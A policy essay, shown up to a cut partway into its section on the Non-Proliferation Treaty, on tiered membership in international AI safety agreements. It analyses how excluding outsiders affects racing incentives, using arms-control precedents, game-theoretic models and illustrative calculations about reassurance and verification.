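# Insiders and Outsiders in International AI Safety Agreements: Tiered Membership, Exclusion and Reassurance

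## What tiered membership is and who gets left outside

A tiered regime is an international agreement whose parties have different rights and duties according to their class of membership. Several proposed AI safety agreements take this form, binding a few developers closely and leaving the rest in a looser tier or outside. A developer here is a state or company that builds, or could soon build, the most capable AI systems. Agreements differ in who may join and who decides, as two arrangements against chemical weapons show.

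The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy their stocks under international inspection. According to the *Article XX Accession* page of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state that did not sign before the treaty entered into force may accede at any time. This is an open door, a rule that admits any applicant who meets stated conditions without a discretionary vote by existing members. By August 2022 the treaty had 193 parties.

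The Australia Group deals with the same weapons, and biological ones too, but it chooses its members. It is an informal group of states that agree on common export controls for materials and equipment with both civilian and military uses. According to the Australia Group's *Membership* page, a country that wants to join writes to the chair, and the participants first decide whether to consider the application. The candidate must then meet every criterion, including making, exporting or transshipping the controlled goods, running an effective licensing system and belonging to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Every participant must also agree to admit it. The group began with fifteen members in 1985, and in June it had 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026).

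In June 2016 India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group, but failed to get the consensus it needed to join another, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group when it joined the Australia Group, as WorldECR (2018), a journal on export controls, reported.

The open treaty still penalizes states that stay out. Its parties may send the most dangerous chemicals only to one another, according to the World Trade Organization's guide *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The United States' *Export administration regulations* ban sales of a second list of chemicals to non-parties after April 29, 2000. For a third list, the seller must obtain an end-use certificate from the buyer's government. These are penalties for non-membership, which apply to everyone outside an agreement however they behave, whereas penalties for conduct apply to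 anyone who breaks the limits, member or not.

The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, justified controls on sales to non-parties partly as a way of promoting universal adherence. That reasoning depends on any state being able to end the controls on it by joining. If a club with a discretionary vote on membership imposed the same controls, an applicant it had refused would have no way to end them.

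### Four positions

Relative to any one agreement, a state or company can stand in one of four positions.

| Position | Say in decisions | Duties | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Full vote | All of them, including the closest inspection | All shared benefits |
| Lesser member | A voice, little or no vote | Some | Selected benefits |
| Outsider in good standing | None | Keeps the main limits by its own decision | Some benefits, which members can withdraw |
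| Outsider under penalty | None | Has accepted none, or has broken the limits | Sanctions, for its conduct or for being outside |

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, drew up an AI version of the upper rows for a network of government bodies that test AI systems. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. Associate members would join working groups and follow decisions without a vote, and observers, who could include companies, would take part in particular projects. Associate status was meant mainly for countries whose AI safety work is at an early stage. Adan and colleagues thought it might also suit countries that have serious programmes but that the core members do not trust, and they suggested that particular Chinese researchers and organisations might enter as associates or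 observers. A lower tier can therefore include both inexperienced and distrusted members, and the distrusted ones will probably resent it more.

An outsider is a developer or state that is not a member, either by choice or because the members refused it. Outsiders in good standing already exist in export control. A country can adopt the Australia Group's rules by its own declaration, with no vote by the participants, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 according to the WTO. The Australia Group (2025) welcomed Albania as the latest of these "unilateral adherents". (The group's own criteria use the words "good standing" differently, for states that belong to a treaty and keep it.)

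A country can be a core member of one agreement and an outsider to another. This matters most for middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real economic, technical or diplomatic weight in AI.

### Compute, chips and frontier training

Most proposed limits on AI are set in terms of computation. During training, a company runs data through an AI system and repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Frontier training is the training of the most capable systems of the day. A system's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

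In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals of the preceding two years and found that most set a threshold of training compute and regulate whatever exceeds it. They use compute because more of it has tended to bring more capability, though this pattern is not guaranteed to hold. The European Union's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". The treaty proposals in the review set their first thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

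Discussion turns quickly to hardware because a developer at the frontier has to own or rent thousands of specialised chips, and the supply chain for those chips is concentrated. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand running at full rate would need less than twelve days. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that others can notice it, withhold it and measure it.

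Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed compute threshold misses more and more of the systems it was meant to cover. Under one draft treaty in the review, the parties would meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Researchers also disagree on whether to count the compute used to improve and run a system after its initial training.

### Why founders start small, and what it costs them

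Climate negotiators have long argued over small founding groups, and Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, sets out the reasons for using them. Bargaining is easier with fewer parties because there are fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike, and delegates behind closed doors have less reason to play to the public. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A handful of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short accord. This is modest evidence for small groups, since the accord was a political statement and no substitute for the treaty, and Falkner himself doubts that such groups can overcome the obstacles to an ambitious global agreement. Two of his other reasons also apply to AI. A club can reserve benefits for those who keep its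 rules, and great powers take more interest in a forum that gives them special status.

AI agreements also raise concerns about secrecy. Adan and colleagues expected safety institutes to hold back details of how a system works, or of how to draw out its full abilities, in case a rival used them to build a stronger one. Companies might also refuse to let a government test their models if the results would be shared with many others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) described further risks for states that do safety research together. The work may inadvertently advance dangerous capabilities or help the weaker partner catch up, and a hostile partner could plant a hidden way into software they build together. These risks depend on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues thought that research on verification, which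 means checking that another party is keeping its promises, was among the safer things for rivals to share.

Control of chips gives founders another reason to keep membership small. If a few states can decide who gets chips, they can enforce a limit on others without their consent and offer chips to those who comply.

One drawback of limiting membership is incomplete coverage. Falkner cites an estimate that about twenty countries account for 75 to 80 percent of the world's emissions. A climate club of those countries could address most of the problem, because emissions are cumulative. AI accidents may be different. If one developer outside the agreement could cause a catastrophe, a group containing four fifths of the world's frontier developers might reduce the risk by far less than four fifths. Adan and colleagues counted China and the United Arab Emirates as close to the frontier, but neither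 was among the ten members of the network of safety institutes at the time.

Exclusion also hurts legitimacy. Falkner notes that proposals for small climate clubs provoked strong reactions, particularly in developing countries that feared being shut out of the negotiations. The Australia Group has a similar problem after forty years. Brockmann (2025) observes in *The Australia Group at 40* that the group's control lists serve in practice as international standards far beyond its membership, and that it faces renewed criticism.

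Founders also know less about those they leave out. Inspecting laboratories and data centres normally requires consent, which outsiders have not given. Members must then rely on intelligence, satellite images and chip sales records, which can show that a data centre exists but reveal little about what runs inside it.

### What an outsider can fear

An outsider's most obvious fear is military. Members' AI systems might find weaknesses in its computer networks faster than its engineers can repair them, or give members' armed forces an advantage it cannot match. An outsider would have evidence of the motive, since Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States designed its semiconductor export controls explicitly to safeguard its lead over China in AI.

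Economic dependence can harm a country even without military conflict. A country without frontier systems would rent them from companies under members' jurisdiction, perhaps for its banks, hospitals and ministries. The members could then raise the price, attach political conditions or cut off the service. A company outside an industry agreement faces a similar risk if its competitors write the safety standards that its customers will expect it to meet.

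Outsiders may also fear an accident caused by someone else. Scholefield and colleagues list the dangers that treaty proposals are meant to address, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that people can no longer control, and none of these would stop at a border. An outsider would bear part of the risk from the members' laboratories without a vote on how members run them. Friendly intentions don't remove this fear, because a member that means no harm can still lose control of a system. The outsider needs evidence about the members' safety practices.

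### Reassuring a rival and protecting an ally

In *Security Assurances*, a paper on how states persuade others to forgo nuclear weapons, Knopf (2010) distinguished several kinds of assurance that officials and scholars tend to conflate. In each kind, one state tries to convince another that it will not harm the other's security or let anyone else harm it.

Deterrence-related assurance is the implicit promise in a threat that the target won't be punished if it complies. Knopf takes the idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling. The threat "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the target believes that he won't be shot if he stops. A penalty for conduct includes this assurance, since a state that keeps to the limits avoids the penalty. A penalty for non-membership gives no such assurance to a state that isn't allowed to join, because that state is penalized whether or not it shows restraint.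 It therefore has one less reason to show any.

Alliance-related assurance is a promise to help an ally if someone attacks it. Reassurance is the use of words or actions to convince a rival that one has no aggressive intentions toward it. In an AI agreement, its purpose is to convince outsiders that members will not use their advantage against them. Diplomats call a promise of help a positive security assurance. A negative security assurance is a promise not to attack or coerce a state that keeps to stated conditions.

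Promises to defend allies and pledges of non-use can undermine each other. Knopf observed that when a nuclear power keeps a large arsenal ready to protect its allies, its pledges of non-use look insincere. The same would hold for a core member that promised to defend its allies with superior AI, because it would have to maintain the superiority that its rivals fear.

Reassurance should work best on a state that is arming because it feels insecure. It may be irrelevant to one that wants to expand, and many states have both motives. The evidence on reassurance is thin. Knopf reviewed three statistical studies in which a defence pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but the effect was modest and reached statistical significance only in some versions of each analysis. None of the three studies measured negative assurances.

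### Promises to outsiders

Members can offer outsiders several things, alone or together:

- Admission on stated terms. An open door is the strong form. Published criteria followed by a vote are worth much less to an applicant with an enemy among the members.
- A negative security assurance. For AI it would have to cover cyberattacks, where the victim may struggle to prove who was responsible, and perhaps the cutting off of chips or services.
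- A share of the benefits, such as access to models, computing power or safety techniques. Giving can serve the giver. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, Bucknall and colleagues recount, because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the designs gave away little about the weapons.
- Transparency about what members are doing. The Open Skies Treaty let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first.
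- Limits on the members themselves, for instance a ceiling on training compute that applies to everyone. This costs members the most, and it is the only item here that reduces the danger of an accident in their own laboratories.

All of these run into the commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker will later have the power and a reason to break. AI may make it worse than usual. Members could make promises while they still need outsiders' restraint, but have systems so capable by the time the benefits are due that they no longer need it. It is harder to take back benefits already delivered than to withhold benefits due in ten years. Knopf reports a condition that the political scientist Andrew Kydd derived from game theory: a gesture persuades when it requires a sacrifice too large for an expansionist state to make, but not so large that it leaves the sender exposed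 if the other side turns out to be the aggressor. A verified limit on members' own training might meet that test, but a declaration of good intentions requires too little sacrifice.

Outsiders send signals as well, and members can misread them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts two kinds of states. Some try to show that their goals are compatible with those of other states to avoid conflict, while others exaggerate the incompatibility to gain leverage. An outsider negotiating its terms of entry has reason to do both, since it wants members to see it as harmless enough to admit but also to think its grievances deserve compensation.

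## How exclusion changes what a developer does

A state left outside an AI agreement can race to build the most capable systems, or it can hold back and rely on the members' promises. It may race even if it would prefer that nobody did. Political scientists and economists have studied the reasons in other settings, mainly arms races and pollution, and call them the security dilemma, free-riding and the commitment problem. Most of their work concerns states. A company outside an industry agreement faces similar pressures, but it can appeal to courts and a government.

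### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described how many of the things a state does to make itself safer unintentionally make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Ramsay MacDonald may well have been sincere when he assured the Japanese between the wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but the British fleet could still threaten Japan.

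Members of an AI agreement could cause the same alarm. If they pooled chips and researchers to find flaws in the software that runs their own banks and power grids, the tools they built would also find flaws in an outsider's networks. The outsider could see that the members had pooled their computing power but, without inspectors inside, could not tell why, so it would start its own programme. The members might then treat that programme as proof that they were right to exclude the outsider.

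Jervis used two games to work out when states can cooperate. In the stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, while one who runs after a rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the others with nothing. Each hunter therefore prefers to stay if the others will. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. If an outsider to an agreement is in a stag hunt, reassurance that the members will hold back can be enough to keep it from racing. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, it would race even if it were certain of that, so someone has to change the payoffs to stop it.

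Researchers disagree about which game describes competition over AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.) Two states that hold back get 3 each, and two that race get 2 each. A state that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. The paper then lowers the payoff for joint racing to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. In a single round, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. The case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects whether its rival races.

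In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) doubted that a handful of states would get stuck in a pure stag hunt, because they could talk to each other and agree to cooperate. If he is right, a race among a few AI powers probably has some other cause as well.

According to Jervis, the main driver of the dilemma is how much a state stands to lose by cooperating while the other side defects. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rivals do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, but Austria, with strong powers on all sides, would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. Outsiders to an AI agreement will differ in the same way. An outsider with nuclear weapons and a domestic supply of chips can tolerate more uncertainty than one that runs its hospitals on rented foreign systems.

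A guarantee can reduce this loss. Jervis discussed a proposal to promise white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He expected the promise to make them more likely to stay, since they would not need to rush to leave before others did. An AI agreement might similarly set aside chips or defensive software that an outsider would receive automatically if a member broke the limits.

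### Free-riding on others' restraint

An outsider may also race because it feels safe enough to leave the sacrifice to others. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem for shared resources such as the climate and the ozone layer. All countries gain if they all cooperate, but Barrett observed that each gains even more by dropping out while the others continue. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and those that sign can withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its parties must find it in their own interest to stay in and comply.

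Barrett built two models of such treaties. In one, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories all depend on one another. The other is a repeated game in which the parties can punish cheating only with punishments they would not later agree to drop. In both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on what they would achieve without cooperating.

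Other economists were more hopeful. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted two theses. The first is that only small groups of countries will ever sign, and the second, from cooperative game theory, is that a grand coalition of all countries can be stable. Barrett (2000) complained that the literature was still confused about whether free-riding was a problem in creating agreements.

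Few states or companies can build frontier AI, so Barrett's pessimism about cooperation among many parties applies less directly. But the temptation to free-ride may be stronger than it is in climate agreements, where a country that keeps burning coal while others cut back gets cheaper energy. A developer that keeps training while others pause may end up in the lead.

Treaty designers often respond to free-riding by penalizing states that don't join. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, restricts trade with non-parties. Such a penalty may persuade a free-rider to join. But a state that the members refused to admit is not really a free-rider, since it may have been willing to accept the duties. It can't escape the penalty by joining, so the penalty gives it one more reason to regard the members as hostile.

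### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why they sometimes fail. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and has reasons to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything.

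In Fearon's model, states A and B divide a stake in each of an endless series of periods. A chooses a division, and B either accepts it or fights, with the winner of the war taking the whole stake from then on. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and rises to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. Once A is stronger it will demand as much as B would give up rather than fight, and nothing A says today can prevent this. B therefore compares fighting now with accepting one generous division followed by an endless run of poor ones. It attacks if

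δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, and c is what war would cost B.

Suppose the stake is worth 1 in each period, δ = 0.9, c = 1, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Holding the whole stake forever is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 4 to B (half of 10, minus the cost of 1). If B waits, A can offer it the entire stake in the first period but will leave it only a tenth in each later period. Waiting is then worth at most 1.9, so B fights. If A's chance rose only to 0.55, waiting could be worth up to 4.15, and the two states could settle.

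In the AI case, A is the group of members and B is an outsider with some means of attacking them. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. An outsider could reason this way even about members it believes to be peaceful, if it expected to depend on them later for the systems that run its economy. Better evidence of A's good intentions would not help, because both states in the model already fully know each other's motives.

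Powell (2006) found that all three kinds of commitment problem Fearon described arise from the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. That risk depends heavily on how large and sudden the shift would be. If AI changes military power gradually, the situation looks more like the second case above, in which the states could settle.

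Fearon also suggested a remedy, in which a rising state limits the sources of its new strength or hands some of them over. It may have good reason to do so if this spares it an attack. He saw the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example of this.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how these pressures combine. In it, a state outside the agreement values an equal place in a cooperative world at 1 and losing the race at 0.

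- Racing is worth (1 − r) × w × U, where r is the risk of catastrophe, w is the state's chance of winning and U is the value of winning.
- Restraint is worth (1 − s) × q × v, where s is the risk of catastrophe under restraint, q is the chance that members keep their promises and v is the value of what they promise.

Let r = 0.2, w = 0.2, U = 2, s = 0.1 and v = 0.6. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32, and restraint is worth 0.9 × q × 0.6 = 0.54q. Restraint is worth more only if q exceeds 0.59. Even with a one-in-five chance of winning the race, the outsider has reason to hold back only if it thinks the members are more likely than not to keep their word.

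| Case | What changes | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Required q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.32 | 0.54q | above 0.59 |
| Penalty for conduct | w falls to 0.05 for racers only | 0.08 | 0.54q | above 0.15 |
| Penalty for non-membership | w falls to 0.05 and v to 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09q | above 0.89 |
| Slowdown by members alone | w rises to 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.54q | no q is enough |

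A penalty for conduct might deny chips to any state caught racing. It makes racing much less attractive without reducing the reward for restraint, so the outsider needs far less trust. The members have to tell racing states from restrained ones, and they will sometimes get it wrong. If they wrongly penalize a restrained outsider one time in four, cutting v to 0.1 in those cases, the required q rises only to 0.19. As mistakes become more common, the penalty turns into one for non-membership, because the outsider is penalized whether or not it races.

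The penalty for non-membership reduces the chance of winning by the same amount. The whole difference comes from v, which is now so low that the outsider would have to be almost certain that the few remaining promises will be kept.

In the last case only the members slow down, which gives the outsider a better chance of winning. Racing is now worth 0.56, while restraint is worth at most 0.54, even if the members' promises are completely reliable. The slowdown would presumably also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that may not make restraint much more attractive. If s fell to 0.05 and nothing else changed, the required q would still be above 0.98, and a fall in r would make racing more attractive again.

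The starting point also assumes that the outsider's restraint halves the risk of catastrophe, which seems high for a small developer when the members are still racing. If r and s are both 0.2, the required q rises from 0.59 to 0.67.

The example also simplifies by treating a lost race as worth nothing. A state that loses a race, or that holds back and is cheated, still exists and may live tolerably well. If either outcome is worth 0.1, the required q in the starting case becomes 0.65. The example also has only one outsider, whereas with two, each would have to worry about the other. The outsider makes a single all-or-nothing choice, while a real state could build up its chip stocks and postpone the decision. Most importantly, the example leaves out a state's options other than racing or holding back.

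### Theft, sabotage and deterrence

One of these is the theft of a trained AI model's weights, the file of numbers that defines the model. A state that copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies were generally thought to be at levels two to three, and that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

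An outsider could therefore keep to the limits in public and still obtain a frontier model by stealing it, which raises the outsider's effective w without any visible racing. Members who expect this will share less with outsiders, so v falls. But theft also shortens the members' lead, which gives them more reason to keep their promises.

The other omission is sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will not let a rival get far ahead in AI, because a very powerful system would threaten their survival whether the rival kept or lost control of it. They argue that these powers will therefore disable threatening projects before it is too late. Each side knows this about the other, which produces a form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

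If this is right, a powerful outsider has more than the two options in the example. Its ability to wreck the members' data centres gives them a reason to keep their promises, so the threat of sabotage could raise q, and sabotage could also replace racing.

The main objection is that the conditions for this deterrence may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect it to be stable only if states can monitor and readily sabotage each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that requirement could change. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and damage the project. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add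 that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on ballistic attack and become unstable.

An outsider has no inspectors in the members' laboratories, so it is more likely to misjudge how close the members are to a dangerous system and to strike too early or too late. Only a few states could credibly threaten a great power's data centres. Most middle powers couldn't, and a company that tried would be committing a crime. MAIM offers these middle powers and companies no protection, and they might be harmed when others strike each other.

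### Two published models

Two papers have modelled choices close to those in the example, though neither includes an outsider.

The first concerns chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove to other states what the chip has done and limit what it can do. An appendix asks whether two rival powers would keep an agreement based on such chips. The model has four quantities:

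- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning a race, compared with cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side which breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cooperation is stable if breaking the agreement is worth less than keeping it:

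U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) might be at most 1.5, reasoning that states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They suggest that P(doom) is at least 0.1. They start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more, and raise the figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous. With these values, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 0.74. Fast detection would keep that chance near 0.5, since the other side could resume racing almost immediately.

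The same inequality describes a leader deciding whether to sign. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still find it worthwhile to join, "given plausible values". Their own example values don't quite produce this result, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. The leader would join if P(doom) were above about 0.17, or if U(W) were below about 1.39. (The appendix also states that cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's chances if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The inequality actually gives 1 − 1/U(W), and the two agree only when U(W) is 2.)

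The assumption that matters most for exclusion is that U(C) = 1 for both sides. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this assumes "a very equal agreement", and add that the weaker state could offer concessions to bring in a reluctant leader. Their numbers leave a lot of room for concessions. A weaker state with a 20 percent chance of winning gets only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from racing. If each unit it gives up is worth as much to the leader, it could concede 0.08 to satisfy the leader and still have 0.92. Even terms worth 0.3 would be better for it than racing. So a very unequal agreement could be stable in the model, provided that the weaker state believed it would receive its share. The model has no counterpart to q, because the chips are supposed to remove the need for trust.

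Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer defeat by humans to destruction by AI, and that valuing both outcomes at zero understates the temptation to cheat. They also treat every violation as total and assume that the agreement collapses once anyone detects one.

The second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two profit-maximizing firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance their AI. Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows.

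Whether firms race or restrain themselves depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average danger of racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms tied at the safety limit cannot begin permanent joint restraint in the kind of equilibrium studied, where firms respond only to current conditions. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both firms no longer is. Between these thresholds, firms may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Self-interested firms can therefore restrain themselves without a government when the risk is high enough.

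The model doesn't directly cover partial participation, because it has only two firms and so no group of members can face an outsider. The nearest case is a leader that slows down while its rival races to catch up. In one example, the leader starts at 0.20, exactly at the safety limit, and the follower at 0.10. If the follower will stop racing when it draws level, the leader is better off slowing down. If the follower will go on racing, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader races even though the gap is small. Applied to an agreement, this suggests that members will be reluctant to slow down unless they expect outsiders to stop at the same limit. Above the upper cutoff, however, a leader gains from slowing down for a short time even against a rival that never will.

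In this model, only the most advanced system can cause a disaster, so a follower adds no risk while it is behind. Members could then safely let outsiders catch up. But in practice, an outsider with poor safety practices might cause a disaster with a system that the leader could run safely.

Fudenberg and Koh also ask what happens if firms can hide their progress for a lag of length L before they release a model. A firm that races in secret throughout the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. Joint restraint fails at low risk however short the lag, but can survive any lag at high risk. At intermediate risk, under a further condition on the maximum hazard, it survives only if the lag is short enough. Independent evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting on its unreleased models.

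### What could make a promise credible

An outsider has to estimate q before it knows how much power the members will have when their promises fall due. The most serious objection to any promise is that a member with a lead large enough to dominate everyone else would lose nothing by breaking it. Jervis made a similar point about states whose strength makes them invulnerable. If such a state would lose little from a breakdown in cooperation, its neighbours have few "hostages for its good behavior".

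A decisive lead may be hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate rivals, and that domination might require a system many generations better than anything they have. Theft and sabotage would make such a gap hard to open. But an outsider can't count on this, so it has to ask which promises it could still rely on if the members did pull far ahead.

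Costly signals are the classic way to show good faith. Fearon explained that if a mere announcement could win concessions, every state would make it whether or not it was true, so nobody would believe it. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Berlin that they would fight, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings as "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Kydd's condition that a gesture must involve a greater sacrifice than an expansionist state would accept follows the same principle.

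Another illustrative calculation shows how such a signal would work. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the members are trustworthy. The members then open their largest data centres to foreign inspectors, which trustworthy members would do 90 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the outsider should now put the chance that the members are trustworthy at 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 67 percent, which is above the 59 percent required in the starting case. A press release that both kinds of member would issue would leave the chance at 40 percent.

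Scholars dispute whether signals like this exist in practice. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, while others think a well-meaning state can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed but is still safe to make. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The participants weren't risking national survival, so the results support the model's logic more than they support any forecast about governments.

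Signals give outsiders little reassurance against a decisive lead. They are evidence of the members' motives only at the time of sending, and members that cooperate only because they still need outsiders' restraint have good reason to send the same signals as members that would cooperate anyway. Governments also change, and as Jervis noted, leaders can't bind their successors. If a later government has an 80 percent chance of honouring the promise, the 67 percent in the illustration falls to 53 percent, below what the outsider needs.

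Verification is more useful if outsiders can carry it out themselves. An inspection report that only members may read does not reassure outsiders. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip design that rival blocs could trust without trusting each other. Each bloc makes its own security processor, every chip carries both, and the chip locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor, because the other bloc's processor would block it. A third country could rely on the same chips as long as it believed that the two blocs were not colluding. Countries outside an agreement between the two blocs might find that hard to believe, since they have reason to fear that the blocs would dominate them jointly.

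Testing the chips is easier to share with outsiders. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examine one finished device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch that contains a thousand compromised devices. An outsider could be allowed to draw and test its own sample.

Detecting a broken promise is only useful to an outsider that can respond. Early detection gives the members a reason to comply while the outsider could still resume racing, cut off supplies or sabotage a data centre. Once the members have a decisive lead, the outsider would still detect cheating but would have no effective response.

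Some chip rules would give outsiders a veto as well as information. In one version of the scheme, the chips stop working normally unless a group of "approvers" renews their software from time to time. A state that held one of the required signatures could block AI development it had not agreed to. Aarne and Petrie see some appeal in this, but warn that one approver could demand concessions from the whole industry, and that a state which had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse to renew everyone else's. Members would be reluctant to give an excluded rival such a veto, and it would last only until they could build enough chips that didn't need the rival's approval.

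Promises that members carry out early depend less on their later goodwill. Suppose members deliver a third of the promised value (0.2 of the 0.6) in instalments while the outsider holds back and before power shifts. In the starting case, restraint is then worth 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4q), and the required q falls from 0.59 to 0.39. If they deliver 0.36 in instalments, the outsider does better by holding back even if it expects nothing more. Each instalment has to depend on continued restraint, because an outsider that received everything at the start could keep it and still race.

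The effect of instalments also depends on what is delivered. If the first instalments are chips that raise the outsider's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3, racing becomes worth 0.48 and the required q rises to 0.83, higher than with no instalments. Medicines or help in securing its networks would add much less to its chance of winning. If the members gained a decisive lead, some delivered benefits could also become worthless, such as defensive software that the members' newer systems can defeat.

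Only Fearon's remedy, limiting the sources of the rising side's strength, addresses the cause of the objection. If the members accept a verified ceiling on their own training, they may never acquire the lead that would let them break their promises. But a ceiling on members alone is the slowdown in the last row of the table, where the outsider's chance of winning rises to 0.35 and no promise is enough to make it hold back. Members would have to combine the ceiling with a penalty for conduct. If that penalty cut a racer's chances by three quarters, as in the second row, racing would be worth 0.14 and the outsider would hold back whenever q was above 0.26.

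## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a closed upper tier with promises to the rest

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best-known tiered regime, and at least one draft treaty on superintelligence uses it as a benchmark. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits all its other parties to do without them. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

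### A class that no state can join

Any state may join the NPT, but its class of membership depends on whether it had tested a nuclear device by a cutoff date. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as printed by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so, China most recently, in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. South Africa joined on those terms in 1991, after dismantling the six bombs it had built.

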